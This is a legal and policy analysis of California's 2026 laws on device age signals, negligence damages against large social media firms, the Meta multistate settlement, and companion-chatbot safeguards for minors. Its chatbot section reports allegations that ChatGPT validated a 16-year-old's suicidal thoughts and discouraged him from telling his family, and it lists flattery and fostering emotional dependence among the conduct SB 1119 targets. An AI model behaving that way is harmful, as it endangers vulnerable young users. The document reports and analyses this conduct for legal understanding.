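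If a father sets up a tablet with himself as the primary user and his nine-year-old daughter borrows it, apps still receive the signal "18 or over". The act imposes no liability when someone other than the primary user uses a shared device, so the girl may see an adult's feed without any company having broken the law. A platform that relied on the signal in good faith is probably safe under AB 1709 too, since it would be neither negligent nor knowingly at fault.

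But if the father has created a child's profile within an app and given her age, the developer must rely on that age for her profile. If the family had instead named the girl as the primary user, her father would get the children's version of each app until he corrected the entry.

Suppose a 14-year-old sets up his own phone and enters a birth year that makes him 19. Under the act, an adult is supposed to enter the user's age, but the operating system doesn't have to check who is entering it. Every app that requests an age signal then receives one identifying him as an adult, and platforms may give him personalized feeds and autoplay.

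A developer must correct the error if it has clear and convincing information about his real age, such as the true birth date he gave when he opened an account two years earlier. It's less clear whether a software estimate based on the videos he watches would qualify. The proposed SB 976 rules would also require social media services to investigate reports that a user is a minor, so his parents could report his age to each service.

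### How accurate each method is near age 16

Nobody can yet measure the error rate of California's age signals because the requirement to send them has not taken effect. The error rate will depend mostly on how often people lie or set up a device for someone else. The other two main methods are already in use, and researchers have tested facial age estimation extensively.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually tests software that companies submit for estimating age from a photograph. In October 2024 the best algorithm for people aged 13 to 16, from the British company Yoti, was wrong by 1.88 years on average, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. An error of that size could make a boy of 14 and a half look 16. The algorithm put only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in the correct age band, and it wrongly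 put about 8% of 8- to 12-year-olds in that band.

Age-estimation software lets far fewer minors pass as adults when it uses a wide safety margin. In NIST's "Challenge 25" test, a person passes as an adult only if the software estimates an age above 25, and the error rate is the share of 14- to 17-year-olds who pass. Biometric Update reported that the best algorithm in the first round, in 2024, let through 4.7% of them. By May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

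California's proposed rules for SB 976 give, as an example of adequate accuracy, a method that mistakes no more than 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds, 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds for adults. The best software could probably meet those figures with a margin like NIST's, but many adults under 25 would then have to prove their age in another way. A margin is less useful for AB 1709's threshold of 16, because most 16- and 17-year-olds, whom that law does not restrict, would also have to do so.

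Estimating age from a face may also be harder in real use than in NIST's test. The data in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) include visa, border-crossing and police photographs, but a service may have to estimate the ages of teenagers who are trying to fool a phone camera. Accuracy also varies between groups, and NIST found larger errors for women's faces.

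Australia commissioned a trial of more than 60 technologies from 48 companies before its minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect. The trial's report, which Biometric Update quotes, found a "grey zone" of about two to three years on either side of an age limit, where estimates are less certain. Some 13- and 14-year-olds could therefore pass as 16. Particle's news digest *Australia's Age-Check Report Backs Under-16 Social Media Ban* says the tests wrongly rejected about 8.5% of 16-year-olds.

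Critics think the trial was too generous. The Free Speech Union of Australia, which campaigns against speech restrictions, says that one recommended system would treat more than 40% of 10-year-olds as over 16. That seems to conflict with the trial's finding that errors almost disappear outside the grey zone. If the figure is right, a platform can't assume that every product performs as well as the best ones.

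A genuine identity document gives an exact birth date, so it can show whether a user is 15 or 16 when their face cannot. Checking a document fails when it is forged or belongs to an older sibling, and many young teenagers have no suitable document.

| Method | Main cause of error near 16 | What the service receives | Status under the proposed SB 976 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device signal | False or outdated entry, or a shared device | An age bracket | Counts as actual knowledge |
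| Facial age estimation | Natural variation in how old people look | An image or video of the face, or a result from a contractor | Allowed, with measures against cheating and bias |
| Identity document | A borrowed or forged document | Usually a name, photograph and birth date | Allowed only alongside another method |

### Privacy, open-source software and shared devices

EFF's main objection is that the penalties will push operating system providers to verify ages with identity documents or facial scans, which the act does not require. It argues that such checks would expose adults' data and end anonymous use of the internet. Supporters can point out that under the act an app receives only an age bracket, no company may share the signal for a purpose the act does not require, and a provider acting in good faith is not liable for a wrong signal. The good-faith protection removes much of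 the incentive EFF describes, although the act does not forbid providers to verify ages.

The pressure is stronger on platforms without a signal, because they are not allowed to accept a user's word. EFF got browsers and websites removed from AB 1856. In *A.B. 1856*, a letter of 15 July, EFF's Rindala Alajaji (2026) withdrew the group's opposition and said the change had prevented a massive expansion of privacy and security risks. But the change also means that a social media site with no app has no right to a signal. To offer a personalized feed, it will have to use a facial scan, a document or another SB 976 method, all of which can reveal more about a user than an age bracket does.

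Businesses make a related argument for the signal. CalChamber's coalition letter on SB 1119 (2026) welcomed the bill's use of AB 1043 because companies would not have to build a second age-check system.

SB 976 requires services to delete age-check data immediately after use, unless another law requires them to keep it. Compliance is worth monitoring because, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the Australian trial found that some providers were keeping personal information in case regulators asked for it later, although no regulator had done so.

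Open-source developers objected that volunteers write many free operating systems, and anyone may copy and change them, so there may be no company that could run an age-signal service or pay a penalty. The exemption in AB 1856 resolves this for operating systems. It does not clearly cover open-source apps, because it changes only who counts as an operating system provider, not who counts as a developer. It could also raise the question of whether Android is exempt, since its core code is open source but most phones sold with it include Google's own software. Exempt systems will send no age signal, so their users can expect more age checks from the platforms themselves.

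Streaming services raised the problem of shared devices and family accounts, according to the Appropriations Committee's analysis. The legislature responded by tying the signal to one primary user and giving priority to the ages in family profiles. This protects companies from liability for a person they could not have identified, but a child who borrows a parent's tablet is protected only if the parent has set up a profile for her and she uses it.

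## Negligence damages against large social media companies (AB 2)

AB 2 increases what a large social media company owes when its negligence injures someone under 18. It works through private lawsuits, whereas only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1709. Under the signed text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2* (2026), the company pays damages, although the bill's official title mentions "civil penalties".

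Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, the state's general negligence rule, already makes people and companies responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. AB 2 only raises the damages in negligence cases that a child could already bring, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2 (Lowenthal)* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 30 June.

### Who is covered and what a child must prove

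AB 2 covers services that meet California's definition of a social media platform and have gross revenues of more than $100 million a year. The text does not specify which year counts or whether revenue from outside California is included. A much smaller platform with users around the world might have reason to dispute both points, but they don't matter for the largest companies. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, and advertising on YouTube alone brought in $40.3 billion.

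A child's lawyer must prove four things:

- Duty: the company owed the child ordinary care. Section 1714 imposes this duty on nearly everyone, but Section 230 rules out claims over users' posts.
- Breach: a reasonable company would have acted differently, for example by fixing a danger it knew about.
- Causation: the company's carelessness was a substantial factor in the injury, though it need not be the only cause.
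- Injury: the child suffered actual harm, such as an eating disorder, and not just a risk of it.

The lawyer has to prove that the company failed to use ordinary care, but not that it knew it was doing harm or knew that the user was under 18. Common Sense Media (2025), the bill's sponsor, described the damages as applying to companies that "knowingly" offered harmful products, and the law's findings use the same word, but the operative text does not require knowledge.

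### How the damages work

A child who proves all four points receives the larger of $5,000 per violation (up to $1 million per child) and three times the actual damages (with no cap). The signed text applies the $1 million cap to each child's total, although one passage in the committee's analysis gives a range of "$5,000 to $1 million per violation".

AB 2 does not define a violation. A court could count each careless design decision, each harmful feature or each day the child used such a feature. At $5,000 each, 200 violations reach the $1 million cap. Once actual damages exceed about $333,333, tripling them always gives more than the cap.

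Suppose a jury finds that a platform's carelessness made a 14-year-old seriously depressed. The jury values his treatment at $50,000 and his suffering at $100,000, so his actual damages are $150,000. The table shows what he would recover if the court counted 40 violations, if it counted 300, and if his injury were far worse.

| Actual damages and violations | Ordinary negligence | $5,000 per violation | Three times actual damages | Award under AB 2 |
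|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000; 40 violations | $150,000 | $200,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| $150,000; 300 violations | $150,000 | $1 million (capped) | $450,000 | $1 million |
| $2 million; 300 violations | $2 million | $1 million (capped) | $6 million | $6 million |

The boy might also claim his ordinary damages, which would bring the first award to $600,000, because the signed text makes AB 2's remedies "cumulative" to those under other laws. But an earlier version of the bill granted the new damages "in addition to any other remedy", and the final text omits that phrase. Courts are also reluctant to compensate the same loss twice, so the lower figure is more likely.

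A winning plaintiff can't recover attorney's fees under AB 2. But injury lawyers usually take a share of the award, so larger awards should make them more willing to accept cases with modest provable losses.

The legislature's findings mention children's deaths, but courts will have to decide how much AB 2 adds in wrongful-death suits. The law triples only "the child's actual damages", and parents in those suits recover for their own losses.

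### Which lawsuits can use AB 2

AB 2 does not apply to any case that was pending on or before 1 January 2027, so families who are already suing can't use it. The law is less clear about new lawsuits over old injuries. It applies "only prospectively", which courts usually take to mean that it covers only conduct after the law takes effect, but that reading would make the separate sentence about pending cases almost unnecessary. A girl who sues in March 2027 over an injury from 2025 could therefore argue for the higher damages, although the general presumption against retroactive laws favors the company.

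AB 2 expires on 1 January 2035 and has no clause that preserves the higher damages for claims still unresolved on that date. California generally pauses the deadline for a child's injury suit until the child turns 18, so someone injured at age eight in 2030 could still sue for ordinary damages in 2041.

### Product design and users' content

For two decades, courts read Section 230 so broadly that suits like these rarely got far. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts listing Ken Zeran's phone number, and Zeran received death threats. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but the posts continued. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his negligence suit, and courts across the country adopted its reasoning.

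*Lemmon v. Snap*, the 2021 case about Snapchat's speed filter, gave plaintiffs another route. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reasoned that a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product is different from a publisher's duties. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees hundreds of consolidated social media suits in Los Angeles, relied on that decision in 2023. She ruled that social media platforms are not "products" under product liability law, but she allowed negligence claims over interactive features that allegedly addict and harm minors regardless of the content.

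A boy who loses sleep because an app plays one video after another all night has a claim about design, since his complaint would be the same whatever the videos showed. If a girl develops an eating disorder after reading users' posts praising starvation, Section 230 bars her claim that the platform should have deleted them.

Recommendations are harder to classify. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl died while imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court (the committee's analysis wrongly names the Ninth), held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had instead treated a site's recommendations as tools for passing on users' content in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). California plaintiffs therefore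 have a stronger case over autoplay or notifications than over a particular recommended video. The reasoning in *Anderson* is also risky for them, because the First Amendment may protect a company's own expression.

### The trials of 2026

The first of the Los Angeles cases to reach a jury was a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides estimate what the others might be worth. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and awarded the plaintiff $6 million. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial, but they remain defendants in the wider proceeding. In June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the next bellwether was scheduled for July.

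New Mexico's attorney general won a different kind of case against Meta the same month, under a state law against misleading consumers. The judge had rejected Meta's argument that Section 230 barred the claims. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, totaling $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations. EPIC reports a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta in New Mexico in August, which may include the jury's penalties.

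A federal trial against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. The attorneys general of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey tried the case, seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties and changes to the platforms, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). In June, Gonzalez Rogers had refused to rule for Meta on the states' claims without a trial, because she found factual disputes about whether Meta had deceived the public, designed harmful features and known that children under 13 were using its services. Meta settled in the trial's second week, before any verdict.

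Hundreds of school districts and individuals still have claims against Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok before Gonzalez Rogers, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

### Why causation is still the hard part

Of these three trials, only the one in Los Angeles produced a verdict on whether a platform's design had injured a particular person. A child suing under AB 2 must prove such an injury, unlike a state seeking penalties, and the new law does not make it easier to prove. She can receive the $5,000 sum without proving how much her injury is worth, but she must first prove that the company's negligence caused it.

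Proving that a platform caused a teenager's harm is difficult. Depression and eating disorders usually have more than one cause, and a defendant can point to bullying at school, family trouble or an earlier illness. Unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. Many use several platforms, so each company can blame the others. Section 230 adds a problem that most injury cases don't have, because the plaintiff must connect the harm to the way the app worked, while the company argues that it came from what other users posted.

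The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed AB 2, argued that most experts see no proof of a direct causal link between social media and poor mental health in teenagers. It cited a 2023 review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which found no evidence of widespread negative changes in adolescents' health. That evidence will help defendants, but it does not settle an individual case, because a feature's average effect does not show whether it badly harmed a particular child. The Los Angeles verdict shows that a plaintiff can persuade a jury, probably most easily with medical records, logs of her use and the company's own research.

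### The Meta settlement

Meta settled on 26 August 2026 with 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them all. Reports that give the number as 29 count only the plaintiffs in the federal case. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), by state attorneys general and Meta, names those plaintiffs.

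Florida, New Mexico and Texas are outside the agreement. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*). Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion. The two totals in news reports differ mainly because one includes this deal. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds it to the other states' maximum of $17.1 billion, for a total of roughly $18 billion.

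PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) breaks down the multistate payments, using the exhibits to the agreement:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed installments | $11.66 billion |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $75 million |
| Separate complaints about sharing Facebook users' data | $459 million |
| Ten contingent installments | $5.02 billion |
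| Maximum | $17.21 billion |

Meta must pay at least $12.19 billion. The Attorney General estimates California's share at $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, though the maximum in the exhibits is closer to $2.2 billion. The agreement earmarks much of the state's share for preventing or treating harm to young people from social media, but the legislature and governor will decide how to spend it.

The states receive the contingent $5 billion only if Meta's competitors accept similar terms. The agreement names TikTok, YouTube and Snap, though some reports mention only the first two, which Meta (2026) publicly urged to join it. All three must adopt comparable time limits and age checks, either through a binding commitment, under a law or voluntarily with an independent audit. Those with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe the states comparable sums. If these conditions aren't met within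 ten years, Meta keeps the money. The Daily Journal reported that Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether these payments would ever come due, but she approved the settlement the same day.

The main product changes for users under 18 are:

- A default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, which only a parent can relax. Messaging, settings and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count.
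- A default block from midnight to 6 a.m., again with an exception for messaging.
- No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and, by default, none during school hours, apart from messages and security notices.
- Pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and a notice after 15 minutes without a break.
- The option of a chronological feed from accounts the teenager follows. Meta must offer it to new users within 10 days of identifying them as teenagers and then every 90 days, unless they turn the reminders off.
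- An autoplay control that parents can lock in the "off" position.
- Hidden like counts. The California Attorney General calls this a ban, but a supervising parent can reverse it.
- No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- A response within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content.

If the competitors adopt the time limits, Meta's rules will tighten to a night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and a daily limit of one hour on each app. The California Attorney General describes this as cutting the daily limit to one hour, but a teenager could still spend an hour on Instagram and another on Facebook.

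Meta must also check ages more strictly. Within a year, any commercial method it uses must misclassify no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. The limits for Meta's own methods are looser at first. If Meta has not assessed a user's age within 14 days of their joining, it must treat them as a teenager, even if they say they are an adult. It must also find and remove children under 13.

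An independent auditor will report on compliance to a committee of attorneys general, and the courts can enforce the terms. Most terms last ten years, but the first-phase time limits last only five unless the competitors join in.

The settlement is weaker than AB 1709 on feeds because it lets a 15-year-old keep the personalized feed that AB 1709 forbids. It requires Meta to have the chronological alternative ready by late December 2026, a few days before AB 1709 takes effect.

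The agreement does not affect private lawsuits, so families can still sue Meta, including under AB 2. The agreement will give them little direct help, because Meta admitted no wrongdoing and the terms bar using the agreement as evidence except to approve, interpret or enforce it. The internal research and messages that the states obtained may be more useful to families.

### Will platforms remove lawful speech or exclude teenagers?

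Opponents, including EFF and the industry group TechNet, argued that AB 2 regulates speech through the threat of damages. They said families would sue over harmful posts as well as harmful features, and companies would limit what teenagers can see in response. They added that because a company can be liable without knowing that a user is a minor, it would have to check everyone's age or shut minors out. The Chamber of Progress warned that isolated teenagers, including some at risk of self-harm, could lose a source of support.

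The sponsors replied that AB 2 changes only how much a platform owes in damages after a plaintiff has proved negligence in court. The California Senate Judiciary Committee agreed. Its staff wrote that platforms already owe their users ordinary care and that section 1714 applies equally to every speaker and every kind of content. The bill does not require anyone to remove a post.

This reply addresses the claim that AB 2 creates a new duty, but not the worry about incentives. The sponsors want higher damages to change how companies behave, but they can't be sure that every change will be one they want. Section 230 offers better reassurance because it generally protects a company from liability for leaving a user's lawful post online, so deleting the post brings little legal benefit. The risk of over-removal is greatest for recommendations, where the law is unsettled. A cautious company might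 stop recommending posts about self-harm, including those that help people recover.

Platforms with few teenage users are the ones more likely to exclude teenagers, because they could save more in expected legal costs than they would lose in advertising revenue. The largest companies are less likely to do so. When Meta faced a demand for about $200 billion, it agreed to restrict teenagers' accounts but still let teenagers use its platforms.

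The committee's argument was weaker when it suggested that the First Amendment does not protect expression that falls below ordinary care and causes harm. It cited *Anderson*, which was about Section 230. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred a damages award against people who had picketed near a soldier's funeral. A platform could raise the same defense against a negligence claim that depends on what its feed expresses.

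### Earlier bills that failed

AB 2 succeeded after three similar bills had failed. AB 2408 (2022) targeted features that addict children. It began as an extension of the negligence rule, but amendments left enforcement to public prosecutors, who could seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. SB 287 (2023) would have made platforms liable for harm from their designs and algorithms, with protection for companies that carried out certain audits. It stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee.

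Lowenthal's AB 3172 (2024) originally proposed the same damages as AB 2. Opponents argued that federal law overrode most of the bill and that it would lead to many meritless lawsuits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The amended Senate text of *AB 3172* allowed only public prosecutors to seek the money, required a "knowing and willful" breach, and cut the cap from $1 million to $250,000 per child. The bill still died on the Senate floor.

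Lowenthal brought back the stronger version as AB 2 that December, with negligence as the standard, the $1 million cap and the right of families to sue. The Assembly passed it 66–0. In the Senate he agreed to let the law expire after eight years but kept all three provisions.

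## Companion chatbots and toys that contain them (SB 1119 and SB 867)

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers said they would prove that the company had rushed the chatbot to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). The family alleges that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of SB 1119 for a 1 July 2026 hearing.

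OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued he had misused ChatGPT and violated its terms of service. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the family's lawyer called this response disturbing.

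In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 suits over ChatGPT and mental health, including the Raines', to proceed together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The litigation was still at an early stage in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman chose the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October, many with claims like those Meta had just settled, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

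If OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is right, repeatedly urging a teenager to seek help was not enough in this case. Referrals remain central to California's rules, which may limit what SB 1119 can achieve.

### What SB 243 already required

Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots, known as operators, to do the following for users of any age:

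- Disclose that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.
- Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.
- Warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.
- Report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on 1 July 2027, without identifying any user.

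Under SB 243, an operator that knew a user was a minor also had to tell the user that they were talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. A person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees.

According to ArcaMax, critics particularly disliked the late start of the annual reports. SB 1119 does not change that date. It replaces the three duties toward known minors with a much longer set and leaves the rules for users of all ages in force.

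### Which chatbots and companies SB 1119 covers

SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot as a system that communicates in ordinary language, adapts its human-like replies to the user, and can meet the user's social needs, including by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce an emotional response.

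A general-purpose assistant can therefore be a companion chatbot even if its maker sells it as a tool for work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples because they can recall earlier chats and use emotional language. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover "some general purpose chatbots".

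The signed text, which GovBuddy reproduces, exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education, and organizations that offer one only to their own staff. It has no matching exemption for high schools. A tutoring bot that can discuss only algebra would probably fall outside the definition, but a general assistant that a school provides to its pupils might not.

SB 1119 defines a child as anyone under 18. An operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone the children's protections (see the section on age checks). Operators that exclude children have few other duties under SB 1119. This could apply to Character.AI, a companion app that announced a ban on under-18s in 2025. If so, a child who gets past the company's age check would have few of the protections described below.

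### Time limits, memory and parental controls

An operator that allows children must apply these default settings, which only a parent can change:

- No more than one hour in a single continuous session.
- No more than two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots.
- No push notifications.
- No "persistent conversational memory", meaning the use of earlier conversations in later ones.

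The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a 15-year-old could spend two hours with ChatGPT and another two with Gemini. The law also doesn't specify how long the break between sessions must last, so a child could reach the one-hour limit, wait a few minutes and start her second hour.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that the limits would cover a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. The legislature kept the limits without an exception for homework. A parent can raise them, but without a linked parent account, the defaults stay in place until the child turns 18.

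The rule on memory is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They can return to a stored conversation as long as the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The text also appears to let the operator turn on memory for them by default if it has effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to risky subjects. For children of any age, the operator may still keep information it needs to keep them safe.

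Parents must be able to adjust every default and to switch off access completely for a child under 16. The operator must actively promote these controls. But SB 1119 doesn't specify how the operator should confirm that a "parent" account belongs to a parent. If the operator doesn't check, a teenager might be able to approve his own settings with a second email address.

The operator must also periodically remind children, in language suited to their age, that they are talking to an AI. SB 243 required that reminder at least every three hours, but SB 1119 sets no interval. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, the operator must test with children and parents whether they can find and use the safety features.

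### What the chatbot may not do with a child

The law lists 14 kinds of conduct that an operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Conduct the operator must try to prevent |
|---|---|
| Health and safety | Encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drinking, drug use, disordered eating or harm to other people; trying to diagnose or treat the child; discouraging the child from raising a health or safety concern with a professional or suitable adult |
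| Sex and romance | Engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with the child; depicting anyone in such material; expressing or simulating romantic interest |
| Emotional dependence | Claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion; claiming a special understanding of the child; encouraging reliance for emotional support; excessive praise; discouraging breaks |
| Money and secrecy | Asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going; showing prohibited advertising; encouraging the child to evade parental controls or hide use |

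One forbidden reply does not by itself prove a violation, because the operator's duty is to take reasonable measures. A family would have to show that the operator's precautions were inadequate. That standard suits a technology whose makers cannot fully predict its replies, but lawyers will argue over how much testing and filtering was reasonable.

Several terms are hard to apply. The law permits a chatbot to comfort a child after a bad day but not to encourage her to rely on it for emotional support, and the difference may depend on a pattern of replies over several weeks. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the ban on diagnosing or treating doesn't separate harmful conduct from ordinary, well-meant answers. The ban exempts only chatbots that are designed for medical use and fall under federal medical-device and health-privacy law.

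The coalition did win a change on flattery. The June version of the bill prohibited "excessively sycophantic" replies, a test that depended on whether the chatbot validated users mainly to keep them engaged. The coalition asked for a rule about specific, identifiable conduct instead. The signed law refers to praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which at least lets a court judge the words without investigating their commercial purpose.

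### Advertising and children's conversations

SB 1119 prohibits advertising based on a child's activity across other companies' services and restricts advertising based on what a child says in a chat. An operator may still show clearly labeled, age-appropriate advertisements related to the current session. It may choose them using the child's age, approximate location, device and expressed interest in goods or services, but it may not use this information to build a profile.

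For example, if a boy asks for advice on buying running shoes, the operator may show him an advertisement for shoes, but if he writes that he feels unattractive, the operator cannot use that to advertise a diet product. The separate ban on advertising within the conversation does not apply to product recommendations that a user explicitly requests.

The operator may not sell a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot. It may use or share the information only as needed to provide or maintain the product, protect safety and security, or deal with legal duties and claims, unless another part of the law allows more. The text doesn't mention training AI models on children's chats. An operator might argue that such training helps "maintain" its product, and a prosecutor could respond that the chatbot would work without that child's conversations. The Center for AI and Digital Policy,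 an advocacy group, had asked for an express ban on such training.

### The crisis protocol and alerts to parents

Every operator that allows children must have a documented protocol to reduce the risk that its chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm. It must provide timely support within the service, with a clear referral to a crisis hotline or text line. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of the following:

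- Notify a parent as soon as practicable, if the parent's account is linked to the child's and the notification does not risk a threat of serious harm to the child. The operator must also tell the child.
- Give the child a quick way to connect directly with 988, the national crisis line, or an equivalent service.

Lecher wrote that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and Senator Steve Padilla's announcement also describes parental notice as a requirement. But under the signed text, an operator can meet its duty with a helpline connection alone, even if a parent's account is linked.

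The stricter June version of the bill would have required an alert, on by default, to a linked parent within 12 hours if the child's account showed a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered, including serious emotional or financial harm. The final version reduces false alarms and protects teenagers' privacy. But a direct connection to a helpline still depends on the child's willingness to use it, while a parent who receives an alert can act even if the child won't. In OpenAI's account of the Raine case, repeated referrals did not prevent the death.

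### One conversation with a 14-year-old

Suppose a 14-year-old girl is using a general-purpose chatbot on her phone in October 2027. The operator knows she is between 13 and 15, and her account is linked to her mother's. After complaining about school, she writes that she has been thinking about hurting herself.

The operator's system must first detect that the message is a sign of risk, and SB 1119 sets no accuracy standard for that detection. The system must then show her a clear referral to a crisis service. The operator must also have taken reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging her, offering a diagnosis, or discouraging her from talking to a suitable adult. If she is being bullied, the chatbot may give her age-appropriate information about bullying.

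Her message may not show a credible and imminent threat. The operator decides whether it does, and SB 1119 doesn't specify whether a person has to review what the software finds. If the operator decides it doesn't, nobody has to tell her mother, and the law doesn't require the operator to preserve the conversation. An operator that sets its threshold too high will send fewer alerts, but a court could later find that its protocol failed to meet the law.

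If she then writes that she intends to harm herself that night, the operator would find it hard to deny that the threat is imminent. It must alert her mother, connect her to a helpline, or both. SB 1119 does not require it to call the police or an ambulance.

An operator that alerts her mother must keep the relevant records of the conversation in an exportable form for at least three years, and may not delete the girl's account during that time. An operator that offers only the helpline connection probably has no such duty at that point, because it applies when the operator has "provided notice". This gives companies a small reason to prefer the helpline, and it could leave a family without evidence.

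The girl might also reach her one-hour limit during this exchange. SB 1119 makes no exception for a crisis, so a careful operator would keep the helpline connection on the screen after the chat ends. The next day, the chatbot may not draw on the conversation as ordinary memory, but the operator may use what it learned to protect her.

The operator's annual report to the Office of Suicide Prevention will include the number of crisis referrals it made, but not the child's name. If the operator later learns that she has died or seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot, it must preserve the records. It must also notify a parent "if practicable", unless it has already alerted one.

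### When a parent may be dangerous

An alert to a parent could make matters worse for some children. A boy may be suicidal because his father hits him, or a girl may have told the chatbot that she is gay and that her parents would throw her out. SB 1119 deals with this partly by barring the imminent-threat alert when it would risk serious harm to the child. The operator must offer the helpline connection instead.

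The law doesn't define serious harm or explain how an operator should assess the risk. The danger may be plain if the child has described violence at home, but the operator has little to go on if she has said nothing about her parents. The operator must tell her that it is notifying a parent, but it doesn't have to tell her in advance or wait for her to object. It must also give children with linked accounts a general disclosure that a parent may be notified about risks. This is honest, but it may lead the children most afraid of their parents to stop confiding in the chatbot.

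An operator can limit the harm by keeping the alert brief, since the law doesn't require the alert to include the conversation or the reason for the child's distress. The preserved records are a greater risk because SB 1119 still allows parents to request a child's personal information under California's general privacy law. A parent might obtain messages about the child's sexuality or the parent's own violence.

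The safety exception also doesn't appear in the later duty to notify a parent after a child has died or seriously harmed herself, and that duty isn't limited to linked accounts. An operator could argue that a dangerous notification is not "practicable", but the word normally means that something can be done, not that it is safe.

The 988 helpline has become less specialized for LGBTQ+ youth, a group that may need it. In July 2025, the federal government ended funding for the option that let callers press 3 to reach counselors for these youth, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The June version of AB 1540, which the board was analyzing, proposed to restore the option in California.

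### Risk assessments and independent audits

Before an operator releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, it must assess the risks to children. The assessment must summarize how it tested for four kinds of harm:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe psychological or emotional harm that is reasonably foreseeable in "a reasonable child"
- highly offensive invasions of privacy
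- unlawful discrimination

The operator must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds and record what it did. If it used only public benchmarks, meaning standard tests anyone can run, it must explain why it did no other testing. One assessment can cover several comparable chatbots.

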